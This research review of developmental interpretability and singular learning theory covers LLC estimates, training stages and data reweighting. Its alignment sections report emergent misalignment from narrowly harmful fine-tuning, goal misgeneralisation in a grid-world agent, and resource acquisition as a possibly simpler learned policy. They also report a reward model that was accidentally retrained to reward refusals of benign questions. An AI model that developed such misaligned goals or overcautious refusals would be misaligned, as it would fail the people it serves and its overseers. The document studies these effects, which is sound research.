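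Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ, but these do not establish which basin is simpler. For p = 53 and K = 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give at most pK/2, about 27,000, for the memorising solution and K(3p − 1)/2, about 81,000, for a typical generalising solution. The two values are hard to compare because the first formula holds the hidden layer's weights fixed and the second lets them vary. The authors add that the second value shrinks if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct units, but the network would have to use fewer than about 340 of the 1,024 for the value to drop below 27,000. The claim that the network ends in a simpler basin therefore rests on the estimated curve.

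### A general solution that networks abandon

Networks can also go the other way, from a general solution to a memorising one. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on regression sequences like those above, but drew the hidden rules from a fixed list of M rules. A network can predict y by ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear rule to examples, which works for any rule. It can also memorise the M rules and average them, with more weight on those that fit the earlier pairs. Memorising always gives the lower loss on sequences from the list, but its advantage shrinks as M grows, and storing a longer list should require a more complex network.

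The trade-off in the free energy formula then suggests three outcomes:

- With a short list, memorising has both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so the network should go straight to it.
- With a list of medium length, memorising has the lower loss but the higher LLC, so the network should approach ridge regression first and memorise later.
- With a long list, the small gain in loss should outweigh the extra complexity only at a very large n, so the network should still be using ridge regression when training stops.

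The networks behaved this way. For M between 16 and 128, their error on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as they memorised the list. From M = 362 upwards, they reached ridge regression and stayed there. Earlier researchers had already reported this fall and rise in error, so the behaviour alone is weak support for the explanation. The LLC estimates are a better test because their order could have contradicted it. At the end of training, the LLC of the memorising networks was higher for larger M, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about the list length where the fall and rise first appeared.

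Some details fit less well. The LLC of the memorising networks stopped increasing above M = 32, perhaps because they had only partly learned the memorising solution. Carroll and colleagues also took the LLC for ridge regression from networks trained on long lists, so they did not compare the two solutions in a single loss landscape. A larger problem is that, under the Bayesian theory, networks must eventually leave ridge regression for any finite M, but above the threshold they never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have been too small, trained too briefly or lost their ability to adapt. They also accept that gradient training may follow a different rule from Bayesian learning.

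### Measuring one head at a time

An LLC for the whole network cannot show which part of it is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes the LLC for single attention heads in the same kind of two-layer language model. The sampler varies only one head's weights. It can also use the loss on one type of data, such as computer code, instead of the usual training mix.

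The heads' LLC curves started out alike and drew apart during training. When Wang and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on the curves, it sorted the heads into the same groups as their own classification by function. The groups included previous-token heads, induction heads and "multigram" heads, which memorise common combinations of tokens. The multigram group also included any head that fitted no other type. Among the multigram heads in the second layer, those with a higher LLC had memorised more combinations.

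At the end of training, two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that this head would specialise in patterns common in code. They then switched off each head and examined which of the network's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters.

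Wang and colleagues looked for coordination between layers by measuring the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only fairly simple patterns. From around the third stage, these values fell relative to those on ordinary text, even in first-layer multigram heads whose role had seemed constant. They guessed that these heads were giving up simple patterns to help the second layer. Interventions supported this for one second-layer head that matches brackets. It came to rely on the first-layer heads for nested brackets, but by the end of training it hardly needed them for unnested ones.

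All this assumes that the estimates rank the heads correctly, even if the values are wrong. Wang and colleagues believe they do, but this may not hold in larger models, because SGLD chains strayed far from the trained weights in the Pythia-1B test.

### Sudden changes from gradual ones

A measure of a whole network can change suddenly even when each of the network's parts changes gradually. Suppose a task needs three abilities at once, and the chance of success is the product of their strengths. If each strength rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.001 to 0.729, but it is only 0.125 at the halfway point, so most of the improvement comes in the second half.

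Induction heads seem to form in a similar way. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers to label an image after seeing two labelled examples in the same sequence. The loss stayed flat while the network guessed between the two labels, then dropped sharply as induction heads formed. The network had several of these heads, and it was about 98% accurate with only the strongest one and about as accurate with only the others. Singh and colleagues held chosen internal signals fixed throughout training, and so identified three subcircuits that develop smoothly but whose interaction may produce the sharp drop.

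This does not refute the stages, because a developmental stage is only the stretch between two plateaus and can be gradual. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief pauses between them. But a sudden switch was the most distinctive prediction of the two-basin calculation, and without it the case for a Bayesian explanation depends on the trade-off between loss and LLC. Gradual stages are also harder to tell apart. Four of the eight boundaries in the two-transformer study are turning points of the LLC curve, where a smooth curve has to be flat. The other four are pauses in a continuing rise or fall, and identifying them depends more on how much one smooths the curve and how flat it must be to count as a pause.

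Saddles can also explain plateaus followed by rapid drops, without reference to a posterior. A saddle is a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions. The slope near it is close to zero, so the network changes slowly there before speeding up. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) describes signs of a transformer escaping a saddle as it learned to predict line breaks. The changes to its attention weights were confined to a few directions, and the loss surface briefly curved downwards in one direction. Starting from smaller weights slowed the transition. The best-developed theory of this kind, for deep linear networks, describes a sequence of increasingly complex solutions, so it doesn't explain the stages of falling LLC either.

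## Does alignment-relevant structure form this way, and can training be steered by it?

The structures in these experiments, such as induction heads, are harmless. But developmental interpretability began as a proposal for AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Hoogland, Murfet and others set out the agenda in 2023. They argued that checking a system's inputs and outputs generally cannot establish what it is computing, and that researchers should also follow its internal structure as it forms, much as biologists study an embryo to understand the adult animal. Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

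1. The important structures in a network form largely in transitions during training.
2. A transition leaves a trace in the geometry of the loss landscape.
3. Researchers can detect this trace without knowing which structure to look for.
4. They could therefore notice dangerous structure, such as a capacity for deception, while it is forming, and then inspect the network, change the training or stop it.

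The first premise was a working hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed. Small networks do develop in stages, but induction heads seem to grow out of parts that develop smoothly. The second premise has the most support, because the estimated LLC changes as known structures form in small transformers. The third has partial support, because the LLC curve showed when the stages occurred in those transformers but not what had changed in them.

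The conclusion still lacks a direct test. The closest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, where training a language model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced this effect by training a very small addition to a model's weights. The direction of the added weights and the model's behaviour changed sharply at the same time. Misalignment can therefore appear in a dynamical transition, but the team did not measure the LLC, so the study doesn't show whether loss geometry would have given a warning.

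### From data to generalisation

A later version of the argument depends less on sudden transitions. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that patterns in the training data shape the loss landscape, the landscape affects which structures form in the network, and those structures determine how it behaves on new inputs. Of these, developers mostly control the data. Even methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, work by changing the data the model effectively learns from.

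Two networks can fit the same data equally well and still behave differently on other inputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the free energy formula to show why this could be dangerous. If a simple, misaligned solution has slightly higher loss than a complex, aligned one, a Bayesian learner may still prefer it until it has enough data.

If the aligned and misaligned solutions have equal loss and the misaligned one has the lower λ, more data of the same kind increases the posterior odds in its favour. If its λ is lower by 5, for example, the odds are n⁵ to 1, ignoring bounded terms, which is 10²⁰ to 1 at 10,000 data points and 10²⁵ to 1 at 100,000. To reverse this, developers need data on which the two solutions differ. If such data raise the misaligned solution's average loss to 0.01 above the aligned solution's, the posterior favours the aligned solution beyond about 4,200 data points.

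Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues extend this to ordinary training only as a hypothesis. They suppose that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer, and that n grows as training continues.

### A mouse that learns to find the corner

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions and receives rewards, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to this setting. It replaces the loss with regret, the best achievable average reward minus the policy's average reward. Each data point is the record of one attempt at the task. Because the record depends on the policy that produced it, the paper weights it by how likely the policy being evaluated is to produce it, relative to the original policy. To leading order,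 the free energy is then nG + λ log n, where G is the regret, so the trade-off between loss and λ becomes one between regret and λ.

They tested this on a simulated mouse that searches for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid and earns more the sooner it arrives. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Training usually went through three phases:

| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC estimate |
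|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply at each phase transition, as the theory predicts. The overall size of the weights grew steadily throughout, so it cannot explain these sudden changes.

The second phase is a small example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in some situations. If training had stopped there, the mouse would have kept going to the corner and missed much of the cheese. But the LLC rose again when the mouse learned the intended policy, so a rise is a sign that something has changed, but we can't tell from it whether the change is bad.

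In the January 2026 version of the study, Elliott and colleagues also made the stronger claim that the LLC can distinguish the policies of phases 2 and 3 even when it is estimated only on episodes with the cheese in the corner. Both policies have zero regret on those episodes, so their rewards do not distinguish them. If the claim holds, loss geometry could reveal a change in a system's goal that does not show up in its measured performance. The mean estimates were 103 and 246, but their spreads were 34 and 149, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The November revision drops the claim from its abstract and conclusion. An appendix still describes the change as "frequently visible", as a spike or a change in slope, but adds that these estimates vary much more within and between runs than the ordinary ones.

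### Susceptibilities and how to invert them

If data shape structure, researchers can also work backwards from a desired structure to the data that would produce it. This requires knowing how each training example affects the network, and retraining once per example would take far too much compute. Researchers instead estimate susceptibilities from samples around a single trained network. A susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of some measured quantity changes when the training data are slightly reweighted.

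Take the measured quantity φ to be the loss on a set of hard questions. Giving one training example more weight shifts the posterior towards parameters that fit this example well. If those parameters also tend to do well on the hard questions, the average loss on those questions falls. More precisely, moving a small share h of the total data weight onto the example multiplies the posterior weight of each parameter setting by exp(−nβh(ℓ − L)), where ℓ is its loss on the example and L its average training loss. Differentiating the average of φ at h = 0, and dividing by nβ, gives

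χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance over the posterior samples.

The table gives an invented case with four samples and three training examples. L is the same for all four samples, so it drops out of the covariance.

| Sample | Loss on hard questions | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
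| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Susceptibility | | −0.0125 | +0.0125 | 0 |

More weight on A lowers the loss on hard questions, more weight on B raises it, and C makes no difference.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses the susceptibilities to choose data weights that produce a desired change in the measured averages. It collects the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each training example. Apart from constant factors, a small change dh in the data weights changes the averages by dμ = χ dh. For a desired dμ, the method sets dh = χ†dμ, where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ. This is the smallest reweighting (in the sum of squares) that produces the desired change. To lower the loss on hard questions in the example, the method raises the weight of A, lowers the weight of B by the same amount and leaves C unchanged.

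### Steering small models

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter language model from the study of stages. Earlier work had found a direction in the susceptibility matrix that links this circuit to repeated sequences in the text. Wang and Murfet used this direction to pick out the tokens that most encourage the circuit, multiplied the weight of those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new models at each setting. At 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At 2 and 4 they formed earlier, and models at 4 often had three instead of the usual one or two. The susceptibilities' role in selecting the examples is more notable than the failure at 0, since a network can be expected not to learn a pattern when the examples of it no longer count.

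The other experiment comes closer to the alignment problem because the training data allow two solutions. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training strings left out cases such as "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore reach perfect training accuracy either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, since only a network that checks nesting rejects them.

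Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in networks that had learned each rule. They used the results to design two kinds of extra training strings on which the two rules agree, then trained 100 networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

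As planned, the "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution, left that of the counting solution nearly unchanged, and led all 100 networks to count. The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions. They lowered it more for the nesting solution, so networks still moved towards nesting, as intended. The LLCs may have changed in this unplanned way because the theory covers very small changes in the data and these were large.

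### A 9-billion-parameter reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied the method to a practical problem with reward models, which score answers so that developers can use the scores to train a chatbot. These models tend to favour long or heavily formatted answers, partly because people's preferred answers in the training data are often longer. The team trained Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, as a reward model on 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

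The team measured the model's loss on three parts of the RM-Bench benchmark. In the easy part, the better answer is also longer or more formatted. In the normal part, the styles match, and in the hard part, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The team aimed for a higher loss on the easy part and a lower loss on the others, computed a weight for every training pair, and retrained the model. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over five runs, with standard errors for the changes.

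| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | −14.0 ± 1.4 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | −1.5 ± 0.4 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | +14.2 ± 1.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | −0.4 ± 0.4 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | −1.4 ± 0.4 |

The model relied less on style but was no more accurate overall. Reweighting the pairs to penalise length alone did far worse. The model ended up more accurate on the hard part than on the easy part, and its RewardBench 2 score fell much more.

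Patterning had one bad side effect. The model's accuracy fell by 44.1 points on the easy versions of RM-Bench safety questions that sound risky but deserve an answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter had negative weights, which the team implemented by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, so retraining on those pairs rewarded refusals. When the team reset all 2,112 weights to 1, the fall shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on the hard part remained.

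A more detailed target, with separate losses for five subject areas, avoided nearly all of this damage. It raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the hard part and 1.7 overall, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

The weights also worked on other models without recalculation. They raised accuracy on the hard part by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and by 13.6 for the 27-billion-parameter version, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the susceptibility estimates, which took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. SteerRM, a rival method that needs no retraining, has gained up to 13.2 points on a different reward model.

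The test was not fully independent, since RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main measure of success, and the team also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing its settings. The requested changes were far too large for the linear approximation to be reliable. Wang and colleagues therefore take the direction of the reweighting from the theory and treat its usefulness at full strength as an experimental finding.

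The method controls training through local geometry. All the posterior samples came from the neighbourhood of one trained model, and the method does not require the network to move between basins. The covariance formula also holds for regular models. The result is therefore good evidence that susceptibilities can guide the choice of training data, but weak evidence that networks learn through Bayesian phase transitions.

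### Objections

Joar Skalse objects that a preference for low λ does not by itself explain good generalisation, and Lau and colleagues concede this. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse argued that the explanation also depends on how a particular network's parameters map to functions, which the general theory does not determine. Troiani and Murfet's bound on description length only partly answers this objection, because a solution with a short description may still have a high λ in a given network.

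Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who considers the agenda one of the most interesting in the field, has related reservations. Kosoy thinks the theory still needs to explain what makes neural networks special among singular models, which might also answer Skalse, and to link ideal Bayesian inference, which is infeasible to compute, to gradient descent. Kosoy suggests extending the theory to a learning algorithm that computers can run in practice. The agenda's proponents reply that the same loss landscape shapes both Bayesian inference and gradient descent. Wang and Murfet count their successful interventions as further evidence of a link, though they still call it a hypothesis.

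Kosoy also doubts that phase transitions should be central, since a theory of generalisation would be valuable with or without them. One answer is that transitions matter most for safety because extrapolation fails during them, while between them a network changes slowly enough for observers to see where it is heading. That is a good reason to look for sudden changes, but looking for them doesn't help with dangerous structure that forms gradually.

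Even if training favours low λ, the simplest solution may not be the intended one. Proponents agree and see this as a reason to do the research. Elliott and colleagues suggest that acquiring resources might be a simpler policy than behaving appropriately in each of many environments, so training could favour it even if its regret is higher. Patterning is a possible remedy, because changing the data can change which solution is simpler. In the bracket experiment, however, Wang and Murfet already had networks that had learned each rule. Developers would have no such examples to measure for a dangerous goal that nobody has identified.

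### From Timaeus to Resolution

Most of the Timaeus researchers now work at Resolution, which launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. They joined members of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist. The organisation plans to pursue several theoretical approaches to alignment at once and to automate much of the research. Its founders write that singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. For that they look to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided.
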